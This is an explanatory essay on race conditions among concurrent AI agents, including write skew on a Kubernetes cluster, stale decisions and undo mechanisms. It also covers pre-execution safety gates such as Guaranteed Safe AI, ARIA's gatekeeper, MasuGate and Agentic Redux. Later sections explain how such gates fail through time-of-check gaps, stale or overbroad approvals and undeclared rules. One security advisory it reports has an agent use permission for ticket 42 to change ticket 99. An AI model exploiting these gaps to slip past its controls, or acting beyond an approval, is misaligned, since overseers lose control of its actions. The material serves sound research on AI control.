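Like much of the code in the online shops, AI agents usually work without transactions. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to read a file or change a server's settings. The model receives each result as text, then either calls another tool or ends the task. When several agents work on the same files or servers, their steps interleave like those of database programs.

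### An agent's run as a transaction

Like the bank's withdrawal program, an agent reads shared data, decides what to change and then writes the changes. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines the agent's whole run as a transaction and reinterprets the four ACID properties for it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also applies the 1976 premise to agents, assuming that an agent running alone from a suitable state completes its task.

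The gap between reading and writing is much longer for an agent than for a database transaction. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Position* that reasoning between tool calls takes seconds to minutes, while the calls themselves take milliseconds. A whole run can last hours. In one of their examples, an agent reads addresses from a configuration file and writes a program that uses them. Meanwhile, another agent updates the file, so the program uses the old addresses.

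Without coordination, agents have roughly the isolation of read uncommitted. An agent keeps what it has read in its context (the text the model receives at each step) and treats an old value as current until it reads the item again. Unlike a snapshot, the context contains values read at different times, so they may never all have been true at once. The agent's writes take effect immediately, so other agents can read half-finished work.

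The usual database remedies work poorly for agents. Agents often search a whole code repository or list every service on a cluster, and most of what they read turns out not to matter. Locking or checking all of it causes many needless conflicts. A retry repeats minutes of reasoning and may produce a different plan. Many writes also can't wait in a private buffer until commit, because an agent debugging a live server has to see the effect of one change before choosing the next.

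Even recording what an agent has read is difficult. Lyu and colleagues cite measurements from S-Bus, a system that reconstructs agents' reads from web traffic. In one coding workload, 74 percent of the reads did not appear in that traffic.

### A repair and a release on one cluster

Lyu and colleagues recorded an anomaly on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. For each service, a Kubernetes "deployment" specifies the image (the packaged version of the program) and the number of copies to run.

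A faulty update had left three deployments, named geo, profile and reservation, on the wrong image. The repair agent had to find and correct every affected deployment. The release agent had to prepare a trial deployment called geo-canary, which would copy geo's current image and later receive a small share of users' traffic. They ran at the same time:

1. The repair agent lists the deployments and finds three with the faulty image.
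2. At 4.5 seconds, the release agent reads geo's image, which is still the faulty one.
3. At 6.1 seconds, the release agent creates geo-canary with that image.
4. At 8.2 seconds, the repair agent corrects the three deployments on its list.

Both agents reported success, but geo-canary still had the faulty image. It was not yet running any copies, so nothing would go wrong until the release began.

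This outcome doesn't occur if the agents run one after the other, in either order. If the repair runs first, the release agent copies the corrected image. If the release runs first, the repair agent finds four faulty deployments and corrects them all. Each agent therefore preserves the invariant that geo-canary, if it exists, has the same image as geo, when it runs without overlap.

With the repair agent as transaction 1, the release agent as transaction 2, and P for "has the faulty image", the history is

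r1[P] r2[geo=faulty] w2[insert canary to P] w1[geo=correct]

The repair agent's search missed a deployment that the release agent then added, and the release agent read an image that the repair agent then replaced. These are two anti-dependencies in opposite directions:

```
            searched for faulty images, then 2 added one
           ---------------------------------------------->
repair (1)                                                 release (2)
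           <----------------------------------------------
            read geo's image, then 1 replaced it
```

This is write skew. One arrow starts at a search, as in the managers' eight-hour example, and the other starts at a single item, as in the bank example. Snapshot isolation would have allowed it because the agents changed different deployments. For the same reason, forbidding agents from changing the same objects, as some agent systems do, would not help. Giving each agent its own copy and merging the copies would not help either, because the changes don't overlap, and nobody can copy a live cluster this way.

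Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done no better, because every step was correct when the agent took it. Their trace gives some reason to doubt this. The repair agent listed the deployments again at the end and saw geo-canary, but judged it outside the incident. A more careful model might have checked geo-canary's image. The agent would still have had to look again at the right moment, which programs using serializable database transactions don't have to do.

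### Agents that edit the same code

Software projects offer many chances for the same failure. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2027) gives an example with two coding agents. One deletes a definition after finding no code that uses it. The other sees the definition and adds code that uses it. The agents edit different files, so the changes merge without a conflict, but the combined program refers to the deleted definition.

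Mraz and colleagues tested four coding tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A planner divided each task into subtasks for several agents, which then followed one of four arrangements:

- Sequential: one subtask at a time.
- Uncoordinated: as many as possible at once, even if some should wait for others.
- Task-ordered: in parallel, but in the order that the plan requires.
- Conflict-ordered: as above, but also ordering any two subtasks when one writes something the other reads or writes.

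The clearest comparison comes from a task in Django, a web framework. One subtask removes an outdated argument from a central component, and three others update the code that uses it. The human-written plan overlooks some dependencies. Two subtasks change the same test file, and one reads an attribute that the first subtask deletes.

Running the subtasks sequentially worked. The task-ordered arrangement took about 40 percent less time than sequential execution, but agents overwrote each other's changes and relied on code that had changed. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planner, which identified the missing dependencies. The repaired plan succeeded with both models and used about as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as sequential execution. It was 1.23 times as fast, which is a time saving of about 19 percent, so the repair gave up roughly half of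 the original time saving.

These figures are averages over five runs of one task, and the planner found the dependencies only after a failure. The other tasks gave different results. In the easiest one, uncoordinated agents repaired earlier mistakes and finished up to 2.4 times as fast. In the remaining two, every planner produced a defective plan, so no arrangement could succeed.

A larger study, *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026), separates failures caused by combining changes from mistakes in the individual changes by counting only tests that pass with each change alone but fail with both. In the paper's example, a program reads prices from a database. One agent makes it keep a copy of each price in memory and changes the existing update function to delete outdated copies. Another agent adds a second update function that writes only to the database. After that function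 lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program still returns 100.

How often interference occurred depended on how the researchers chose the tasks. They first had agents separately redo 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had already accepted, and one of 834 runs showed interference. They then constructed tasks in which a scripted change renamed a function, added a required argument to it or changed the type of its result while an agent wrote code that used the function. Interference occurred in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a message describing the finished change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded.

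The accepted changes had probably become compatible during development and review, while the constructed tasks almost guarantee a conflict, so neither rate measures how often agents interfere with each other in everyday work. The message is also a best case, because an agent working in parallel could not describe a change it had not finished.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, study what happens when two developers give separate requests to separate agents. In a simple example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and the other wants the option of descending order. Both agents replace the same line of code. In their terms, requests are contradictory if they need incompatible edits to the same code, although a combined solution exists, and complementary if the two pieces of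 code must work together. Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests in these shares of cases:

| Requests | One agent with both requests | Two agents in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 62% | 16% |
| Complementary | 86% | 57% |

Poor isolation causes only part of this loss. Even when the two agents took turns, they succeeded in only about half of the cases. An agent that has only its own developer's request may replace code that the other request needs. Such a change isn't individually correct with respect to both requests, so serializability can't prevent the failure.

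Telling the agents about each other made little difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. They usually discussed the right topics, but some read messages too late or agreed on a design and then did not follow it.

### Decisions based on old data

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, measures a simpler event than write skew. An agent's decision is stale if another agent changes an item between the first agent's read and its write:

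read by agent 1 < write by agent 2 < write by agent 1

The new value must also differ from the one that agent 1 read. For example, agent 1 reads a travel date of 14 June and starts preparing a flight booking. The user then changes the date to 21 June through another agent, but agent 1 still books the flight for 14 June.

This booking is a mistake for the traveller, but the history can still be serializable, with the booking ordered before the change of date. It isn't write skew, because write skew needs a cycle and this history has only one anti-dependency. A count of stale decisions can therefore include cases that don't violate serializability.

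Khan ran 100 sessions of each of three workloads with GPT-4o. In the first, a planner finishes before an executor starts. In the second, agents report, prioritise and resolve a support ticket. In the third, an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either writes to it. A second round compared different kinds of protection, again with 100 sessions for each combination. The table shows the share of sessions with a stale decision:

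| Workload | First round | Second round, unprotected | Snapshot isolation | Locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and execute | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Support ticket | 35% | 33% | 3% | 0% |
| Edit and review | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Khan designed the first workload to avoid stale decisions and the third to guarantee them, so the 1 and 100 percent figures mainly show that the detector works. Only the result of the support ticket workload depended on how the agents behaved.

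The "snapshot isolation" in this experiment is stricter than the 1995 definition. When an agent writes, the system checks whether anything that agent read has changed, which is closer to optimistic validation. But the system skips this check if the agent writes nothing. In the three failed sessions, the reporting agent wrote the ticket twice. The prioritising agent read the first version and passed on its decision without writing to the shared data, so the system never checked whether the ticket had changed. A database has the same problem when a user looks up a batch number in one transaction and acts on it in another.

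A stale read doesn't always affect an agent's decision. Khan gave agents the old and new values in turn and compared their answers. The reviewer agent's answer changed in all 43 cases, the support engineer's in 18 of 33, and the editor's in none of 100. The editor's answers stayed the same because it was writing text that did not depend on what it had read.

Stale decisions also seem rare in the public record. Khan found none in 600 recorded runs from six agent frameworks. However, few of those runs had agents reading and writing the same data, and the software could not interpret another 642 runs in the collection. In a test based on common example programs, stale decisions occurred in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of 500 without one. The risk therefore depends mostly on whether agents share data they can change.

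### What waiting and retrying cost

Lyu and colleagues replayed the Kubernetes case with different kinds of concurrency control, including their own system, CoAgent. Running the agents one after the other took 50.2 seconds.

| Method | Time | Image of geo-canary |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 31.8 s | faulty |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | correct |
| Optimistic validation | 63.7 s | correct |
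| CoAgent | 32.8 s | correct |

With locking, both agents started by reading much of the cluster and kept their read locks, so the release agent could not add a deployment and the repair agent could not change geo. After about 16 seconds, the system detected the deadlock and aborted the release agent. The release agent had to wait for the repair to finish before starting again, and spent about 21 seconds waiting in total.

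With optimistic validation, both agents ran without waiting. But the release agent had read the whole cluster at the start, so all three repairs conflicted with that read. The agent failed validation at the end and repeated about 32 seconds of work, even though only geo's image mattered to its task.

Khan found less overhead. The check on reads increased token use by about 8 percent in one workload and did not clearly increase it in the others. Locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o, and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Khan increased the competition for data, each abort made an agent repeat about one reasoning step.

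These results are compatible because an abort in Khan's tests meant repeating a single short step, whereas in the Kubernetes case it meant repeating most of a run. Shorter transactions therefore leave less work to repeat after an abort, but they don't protect decisions that rely on reads from an earlier transaction.

### An order fixed at launch

CoAgent aims to avoid both long waits and complete retries. It relies on the model to judge whether a change matters and to repair only the affected part of its work. The system sits between the agents and their tools, and each tool declares which objects it reads and writes. CoAgent assigns the agents a fixed order when they start, and the final result should be the same as if they had run one at a time in that order.

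The protocol works as follows:

1. Read. An agent receives the value that it would see at its place in the order, as far as the writes so far allow. CoAgent includes changes by earlier agents and leaves out changes by later ones, even if they have already happened.
2. Write. The change takes effect immediately on the live system.
3. Notify. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has read, CoAgent sends the later agent the new value before its next step of reasoning.
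4. Repair. The later agent decides whether the change affects its plan. If so, it redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.
5. Reorder. If a later agent has already written to the object, CoAgent undoes that write, makes the earlier agent's change, and then applies the later write again. It can skip this if the later write replaces the whole value, because the earlier one would not have survived anyway.

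"Earlier" and "later" here refer to the fixed order, not time. To return the right value in step 1, CoAgent can use a saved copy of a file or the saved result of a previous command. If neither is possible, it temporarily undoes the later agents' changes and reads the live system.

In the Kubernetes case, the repair agent came first in the order, so its search was supposed to miss geo-canary, and the anti-dependency from the repair to the release was harmless. The anti-dependency from the release to the repair went against the order. When the repair agent corrected geo 15.7 seconds into this run, CoAgent notified the release agent, which reread the image and changed geo-canary to match, leaving the rest of its work in place. It finished 6.4 seconds after the repair of geo. Because the release no longer used the old image, the cycle was gone.

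Notifications between agents have to go in only one direction. Suppose x and y are both 8. One agent sets x to half of y while another sets y to half of x, so both write 4. If each is then notified of the other's change and recalculates, the numbers keep shrinking and the agents never finish. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 4 and ignores the change to y. The second is notified that x is 4, sets y to 2 and stops. This is the same result as running the agents one after the other.

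Lyu and colleagues prove that the result is serializable once all the agents have finished and dealt with their notifications. The proof requires three assumptions about the agents:

- An agent that runs alone from a suitable state completes its task.
- Every action on shared data goes through a registered tool that correctly declares what it reads and writes, and an agent deals with its notifications before acting again.
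- A notified agent correctly judges whether the change matters and repairs exactly the steps that depended on it.

The first is the old assumption that each transaction is correct on its own. The third has no counterpart in ordinary databases, where a program never has to judge whether a conflict matters.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Step 5 works only if CoAgent can reverse a write, so each tool that changes something has three parts. The first saves what an undo would need, the second makes the change, and the third restores the earlier state to undo the change. For example, before deleting a database, the tool saves its structure and contents, which couldn't otherwise be recovered.

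An email or a payment can't be undone. CoAgent delays such an action until every earlier agent has committed, so no notification can arrive after it. This makes some agents wait, but only for irreversible actions.

Registering an undo step comes from sagas, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for long database transactions in 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga divides a long transaction into short ones and gives each a compensating operation. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating operations for the steps already done. Several agent systems work this way. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans a workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS records each action so that a separate undo agent can reverse it.

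Compensation alone does not provide isolation. A second agent may read a change and act on it before the first agent undoes it. If the second agent has already sent an email, undoing the change will not retract the email. Khan tested a safeguard that records which operations depend on which and, when one is aborted, also aborts those that depend on it. In 120 sessions where a supervising agent withdrew a plan, the safeguard prevented every such failure, while the unprotected system left invalid results each time.

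*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always erase an agent's record of recent events by deleting the latest part of its context, but it can undo only some changes to the outside world. The agent may repeat a payment if the system erases only the record of it, or rely on a change that no longer exists if the system undoes the change but keeps the record.

*UndoBench* (2026) tests agents with faults that occur before a change, during it, or after it takes effect but before the confirmation arrives. In the last case, an agent that retries a payment may pay twice. Mraz and colleagues propose attaching the same identifier to every attempt so that the receiving service can recognise a retry.

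Another approach delays external effects until the whole task is ready to commit. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) holds back irreversible actions until the combined steps have been checked. This works better for an email sent at the end of a task than for a server change whose effect the agent needs to observe. Support for undoing actions is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

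### Does CoAgent make agents serializable?

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks. They took five tasks from a simulated office and five from a collection of Kubernetes incidents, then wrote a second task for each that would conflict with it. They ran every pair ten times with each method, using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. A trial passed if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

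| Method | Speed compared with serial | Tokens compared with serial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | about the same | 13% of trials passed |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic retry | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | about 5 percentage points below serial |

Locking and optimistic retry passed far more often than no coordination, but they lost almost all of the speed. CoAgent kept most of it. The researchers built every pair to conflict, so the low pass rate without coordination is not typical of agents.

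In five of the 100 CoAgent trials, the agent received the notification but misjudged whether it mattered, and the results matched neither serial order. These misjudgments break the third assumption, so the proof does not apply to those trials. CoAgent therefore guarantees serializability only if the agents judge every conflict correctly, which one inexpensive model did in about 95 percent of the 100 trials.

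CoAgent therefore relies on the agents to do part of the work that a serializable database does itself. Even if each conflict had only an independent 5 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one bad result in 20 conflicts would be 64 percent. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes, but the researchers did not test the ten pairs with one.

The second assumption can fail too, because an agent with unrestricted access to the command line could read or change things without declaring them. CoAgent therefore provides a separate agent that builds suitable tools on request. In a test with 71 Kubernetes tasks, this agent built 25 tools. The agent using them completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary command line. These agents worked on one task at a time, so the test does not show whether the declarations were complete enough to prevent conflicts. If a tool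 doesn't declare something it reads, CoAgent will not send the notification. It also cannot detect changes by people or programs that bypass it.

The guarantee also applies only to the state after all the agents have finished. Until then, people and other systems can see changes that CoAgent may still undo or an agent may still repair. In the Kubernetes case, geo-canary had the faulty image for a few seconds but received no traffic. If it had been live, some users would have reached the faulty version before the repair.

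*ATM* (2026) approves or rejects a code change before the agent writes it. The paper also describes ATCC as adjusting its concurrency control method for agents that work with databases. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that its agents can't produce write skew, because every state they can reach satisfies the declared invariants. Like an SQL assertion, this guarantee covers only the rules that someone has written down.

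### When the instructions change too

Agents depend on more than the data they were asked to work with. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (Mozafari, 2026) describes an agent that collects evidence about a supplier under one policy and then pauses for human approval. During the pause, the company adopts a stricter policy, rebuilds its search index and changes the meaning of a risk score. When the agent resumes, it may combine evidence collected under the old policy with a score that now means something else. Every tool call succeeds, and ordinary database snapshot isolation would not prevent the error.

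Mozafari therefore treats each new version of a policy, prompt, model or tool as a concurrent write. The proposed remedy records which versions a run has used, keeps them the same after a pause, and checks that they are compatible. Of 100 popular projects built with LangGraph, a framework for long-running agents, 54 could save and resume their work, and four of those resumed without visible protection against such changes. The audit covered only source code, so it found possible failures but could not confirm that any had occurred.

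Keeping the old version is sometimes wrong. If a supplier loses its safety certificate while an agent is preparing an order, the order should not go through just because the certificate was valid at the start. He and Yu (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Commit* that a serializable database could still accept this order, because it has no record that the agent relied on the certificate.

In the stricter version of their method, the system records every input the agent received, including documents, policies and approvals. It then checks that they are all still valid and prevents them from changing until the order has committed. A weaker version lets the order proceed after an input has changed if the order still satisfies the current rules. The prototype prevented every anomaly that He and Yu introduced in their tests and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit, a small delay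 compared with the seconds or minutes an agent spends reasoning. The method works only if the systems that issue certificates and approvals also take part. Otherwise, an issuer could revoke a certificate between the check and the commit.

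## If every AI action is checked before it runs, can the result still be unsafe?

He and Yu check an agent's inputs just before its order commits. Their check is an example of a gate, a checker that must approve each AI action before the system carries it out. Some AI safety researchers hope that gates can make even very capable AI systems safe to use. But the couple's withdrawals and the doctors' shift changes were also checked, and every check passed.

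### Gates with mathematical guarantees

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose surrounding an AI system with three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. It may provide a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

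They argue that testing can't give the same assurance, because testers may miss a serious failure. A verifier also doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system works internally. It can examine the system before anyone uses it, or be required to approve each output.

David Dalrymple later directed a programme based on this idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the goal as a "gatekeeper" AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid. According to the *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA also looked for teams to use the gatekeeper in clinical trials and telecommunications.

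ARIA has since cancelled the part of the plan that would have developed specialised AI models for this work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on tools for producing mathematical proofs with AI, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page announces eight new projects, with £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One of their aims is to contain AI agents.

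Other researchers have built narrower gates that check, for example, whether an agent's action stays within a budget or whether its approval is still valid. These checks don't require a model of the whole world.

### What a gate approves

A simple model of a gate leaves out uncertainty and treats the world as a database. Let s be the current state, and let an action a be a function that turns s into a new state, a(s). For an invariant I, the gate follows this rule:

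approve a in state s if I(a(s)) is true

Suppose a company lets its AI agents spend at most 100 in total, and they have already spent 40. Two agents each propose a purchase of 40. The gate has the right invariant and an accurate record of the state, and it never miscalculates. Even so, this can happen:

| Step | Total spent | What the gate calculates |
|---|---|---|
| The gate approves purchase A | 40 | 40 + 40 = 80 |
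| The gate approves purchase B | 40 | 40 + 40 = 80 |
| One agent makes purchase A | 80 | |
| The other agent makes purchase B | 120 | |

Each approval was correct for the state the gate had checked. The gate computed A(40) and B(40), both 80, but the company ended up with B(A(40)), which is 120.

The transaction here is the gate's check plus the purchase, with the check as its read and the purchase as its write. It is individually correct, because running both from any valid state leaves a valid state. The purchase alone is not, because adding 40 breaks the limit if the agents have already spent more than 60. If each purchase adds its own row to a list of payments, the result is write skew, because each check read the list without the other payment, just as each manager's search missed the other's assignment.

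### Checking and acting in one step

The limit holds if the gate checks and carries out each purchase as one indivisible step. Purchase A raises the total to 80. The gate then rejects purchase B because it would raise the total to 120. The induction that proved serializability safe works here too, because each step either leaves the state unchanged or moves it to a state that passed the gate's check.

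This is true whatever the agents propose. Even if an agent has misread the budget, followed an attacker's instructions or prepared its request an hour ago, the gate still uses the total at the moment of the purchase.

During this step, nothing may change the data that the invariant depends on, but the rest of the company can keep working. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a gate called MasuGate that works this way. A tool's provider declares which data the tool's rules and actions use, such as the research team's budget. MasuGate locks only that data, checks the rule and commits the action before releasing the lock, so teams with separate budgets can act at the same time.

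The induction also requires every change to the budget to go through the gate. Peng and Wu's guarantee does not cover an administrator who edits the database directly or another tool that spends the same money without using the same locks.

### When the approval is older than the state

Many gates only return a decision, and the agent's software acts on it later. If approved actions wait in a queue, the state can change before they run. Separate gates for separate agents cause the same problem if each checks its own copy of the state, because a spending limit is not invariant confluent, meaning that purchases that each stay within the limit can exceed it when combined.

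Peng and Wu give an example in which a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day. Two agents each transfer one credit from different accounts, both checks pass, and the team ends up spending 11. In a larger test, 256 transfers competed for budgets that had room for 50. About 80 went through when the system checked first and acted afterwards, whether it used a simple check or Cedar, an existing program for evaluating access rules. MasuGate allowed exactly 50, as did a single lock around the whole process. Peng and Wu designed the test to cause conflicts, so it doesn't show how often real budgets fail this way.

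Human approval can lengthen the delay to hours. Suppose the team has spent 9 credits and a person is reviewing one transfer when another goes through. If the person then approves the first transfer and the system carries it out without checking the rule again, the total is again 11. MasuGate can recheck the rule after the person decides, but it may refuse a transfer that the person just approved. Or it can reserve the credit during the review, as in the escrow method. The approval then remains usable, but nobody else can spend that credit in the meantime.

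These failures don't refute guaranteed safe AI as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, because their definition requires the world model to cover all relevant future effects of the AI system and its environment. Those effects should include purchases that the gate has approved but no agent has made yet. A gate that counted those purchases would refuse purchase B. The danger is that a developer verifies each action separately and assumes nothing else will happen before it runs.

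The same question applies to ARIA's new tools. Ammann wants a database that can require a proof with each write. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the system would merge the changes later. This is safe for a library of theorems, because a theorem proved on one copy stays true when other agents add more. But two purchases that are each valid on separate copies can together exceed a budget, so the system would also have to check the merged state. The plan does mention merge conflicts that identify the violated constraint.

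### Gaps between check and use

Security researchers call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which a program checks a condition that stops being true before the program acts on it. Such gaps are not always write skew. Suppose an owner revokes an approval while an agent is preparing to deploy some code, and the agent deploys it anyway. The history is serializable, as it was with the flight booked for the old date, but the owner will still object to the deployment.

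Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, carried out the first study of these gaps in AI agents. They examined 66 tasks with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools, and judged that 56 could go wrong if something changed between two steps. They then rewrote the user's request, monitored for risky sequences of tool calls, and combined pairs of calls into one tool. Together, these defences reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence only from 12 to 8 percent. The monitor detected at most a quarter of the vulnerable tasks.

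The combined tools reduced the delay between two calls from about 1.7 seconds to less than a tenth of a second. This gives an attacker much less time, but another program can still act between the calls unless the service handles both as one transaction.

Little other research has been done specifically on these gaps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, places only two papers in this category. One is Lilienthal and Hong's. The other found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, which can act on a web page that has changed since they planned what to do on it.

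Products have had these faults too. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about fixed faults in three agent products. In five, an approval remained usable after the facts behind it had changed, for example because someone had rewritten the approved script. LangChain and OpenHands, two toolkits for building agents, also run approved calls without checking that the approval is still valid. In one experiment, the owner revoked permission to publish code 12 times while agents were working. A service that checked only whether the code and its destination had changed published the code every time, but one that also checked the permission when publishing never did.

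Checking again immediately before an action runs can still leave the result unsafe, because the data can change between the check and the write. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* with 16 kinds of infrastructure task on PostgreSQL, forcing a change to arrive exactly between the last check and the write. The result was unsafe in 45.5 percent of trials, the same rate as with no check. When the check was part of the write, none of the 3,520 trials broke a declared condition. The timing was artificial, so 45.5 percent is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

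A gate can also be too strict about changes. Suppose an agent wants to release a dataset that has passed validation, and another program then updates an audit field in the dataset's record. A gate that blocks actions whenever the record's version number changes would stop the release unnecessarily. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, a gate of this kind blocked 80 percent of the harmless cases, while one that checked the relevant conditions blocked none.

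The system has to supply the version number, because a model may copy it wrongly. When the gate used the number in the model's request, 4.9 percent of decisions led to an unsafe write because the model's wrong number happened to match the new version.

### Actions that carry their own check

An agent could instead submit a small program that includes a check, along with a proof that the program preserves the invariant. For the spending limit, the program might read the total and add a payment of 40 only if the total is at most 60. The gate would not need to check the current state, because the proof covers every valid starting state, and its approval would remain valid as long as the invariant didn't change.

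However, the proof covers only what the program does when it runs alone. A programmer could prove the doctors' program correct, yet two overlapping runs left the shift empty. If two copies of the purchase program run at the same time under snapshot isolation, both read a total of 40 and both pay. At the serializable level, one of them has to take account of the other's payment, so it finds a total of 80 and stops. The gate's proof therefore protects the limit only if the system that runs the programs keeps them from interfering with each other.

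Putting the check and the write in one database command doesn't always prevent an unsafe result. It worked in Zheng and colleagues' main tests because each condition concerned the same row that the command changed, and only one transaction can change a row at a time. A purchase that adds a new row has the same problem as the managers' assignments, because its condition depends on all the other payments. For such cases, He and Yu require every program that writes to the database to lock a shared record first and hold the lock until it commits. If one program doesn't do this, or reads the data before it has the lock, their proof no longer applies.

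The gate could also demand a proof that nothing the other programs do can invalidate the check before the action takes effect. This is much harder, and Ammann acknowledges that proving a complex concurrent system safe in every possible order of execution may not be feasible. The hope is that AI systems can find compact evidence that is hard to discover but easy to check.

### A rule that is too weak

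Even perfect isolation can't prevent an unsafe result if the gate applies the wrong rule. Suppose the gate approves any purchase of at most 50, whatever the total, and the agents have already spent 40. One agent spends another 40, which brings the total to 80. After that purchase has finished, a second agent spends 40, and the total reaches 120.

Serializability makes no difference, because the purchases already ran one at a time. Under this rule, a transaction that combines the check and the purchase isn't correct even when it runs alone. Peng and Wu note that a cap on each transfer is easy to enforce because the gate needs only the request, but for the same reason it can't limit total spending. A cap on the risk of each action has the same weakness, since many small risks can add up to a large one.

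In a related failure, the gate checks something other than what the agent does. In 12 of the 17 advisories Santos-Grueiro studied, nothing had changed since the approval, but the approval had never covered the action the agent carried out. For example, an agent with permission to update ticket 42 might use that permission to change ticket 99.

A rule that uses only local information can still be safe if following it guarantees the invariant. The company could divide the remaining 60 and give each agent's gate a limit of 30, as the two bank branches did with the couple's money. This is safe if each gate checks its limit and pays in one step. However, neither agent could then make a purchase of 40, even though the company could afford one.

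### A theorem about write skew

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* describes Agentic Redux, a system that checks the invariants themselves at the moment of each change. In its example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One tries to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each sees only its own part of the data.

In Agentic Redux, these agents can't change the shared state. They send proposals to a "meta-agent", which has access to all the data. Despite its name, this is an ordinary program that goes through a fixed list of invariants and needs no language model to decide. It handles proposals as follows:

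1. Take one proposal.
2. Calculate the state that the proposed action would produce from the current state.
3. Test each declared invariant on that new state.
4. If every test passes, commit the new state. If one fails, leave the state unchanged and either reject the proposal or refer it to a person, depending on the invariant.
5. Record the decision in a permanent log.

The main theorem is that if the initial state satisfies the invariants, so does every state the system can reach. It follows by the same induction as before, because only an approved proposal can change the state, and the meta-agent approves a proposal only after testing its result. The theorem holds for any order of proposals, even if some come from faulty or hostile agents. In the $100,000 budget example, whichever purchase comes second fails the test.

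Freedom from write skew follows immediately because of how the paper defines write skew: a run has it if it reaches a state that breaks a "cross-cutting" invariant, one that depends on more data than any single agent can see. The usual database definition requires two overlapping transactions, but this one counts any violation of such an invariant, whether or not transactions overlap. The paper's definition also excludes anomalies that break no declared invariant, such as the one in which two transactions swapped the values of x and y.

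The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- The initial state is valid.
- The declared invariants express what people actually want.
- Every change to the shared state goes through the meta-agent.
- The meta-agent handles one proposal at a time, and nothing changes the state between its tests and the commit.

The last two conditions depend on ordinary software, which may contain bugs. The paper therefore recommends a separate monitoring layer to catch the behaviour that the theorem rules out.

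A human supervisor may approve a change that breaks an invariant, so the paper extends the theorem to human decisions only when every change by the supervisor preserves the invariants. It also assumes that all other activity stops until the supervisor decides. This prevents an approval from going out of date, but a slow supervisor would hold up every agent.

### Rules that nobody has written down

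The most obvious objection to the model is that many safety conditions are never declared as invariants. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their gates' conditions did not cover, and the gates let all five through. They also removed conditions on purpose. In tests with several models, leaving out the company policy condition made 8.3 percent of decisions unsafe.

A rule such as "never give harmful advice" is harder to write down than a spending limit. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that specifications are hard to write for general-purpose AI systems, but reply that most approaches to AI safety share this difficulty because they also have to define what the system should aim for. AI systems could help by suggesting rules and finding cases where two versions of a rule give different results. A rule can also forbid more than necessary, and some simple rules would already be valuable,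 such as one that prevents a DNA synthesiser from making certain pathogens.

Serializability is another partial answer because it protects undeclared rules as long as each agent preserves them when working alone. A capable agent with accurate information may follow many rules that nobody has given it, such as not deleting a file that other work needs. Isolation keeps that information valid when many agents work at once. A gate enforces declared rules even when an agent ignores them. Using both would prevent more failures than using either one, but neither would stop an agent that breaks an undeclared rule when working alone.

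### State outside the system

A gate checks actions against recorded data, which may be incomplete. For example, an employee's company card payment might not have reached the database yet, and locking the database can't prevent that delay.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model should include uncertainty. Where people are hard to predict, it can allow for a range of behaviour, and the verifier then has to show that the action is safe in every case. Suppose the recorded total is 40 and unrecorded card payments could total up to 20. The gate should assume that the company has spent 60, which leaves just enough for a purchase of 40. If the unrecorded payments could reach 30, the gate would have to refuse the purchase. This worst-case reasoning, also used in escrow, will sometimes block a purchase that the company could afford.

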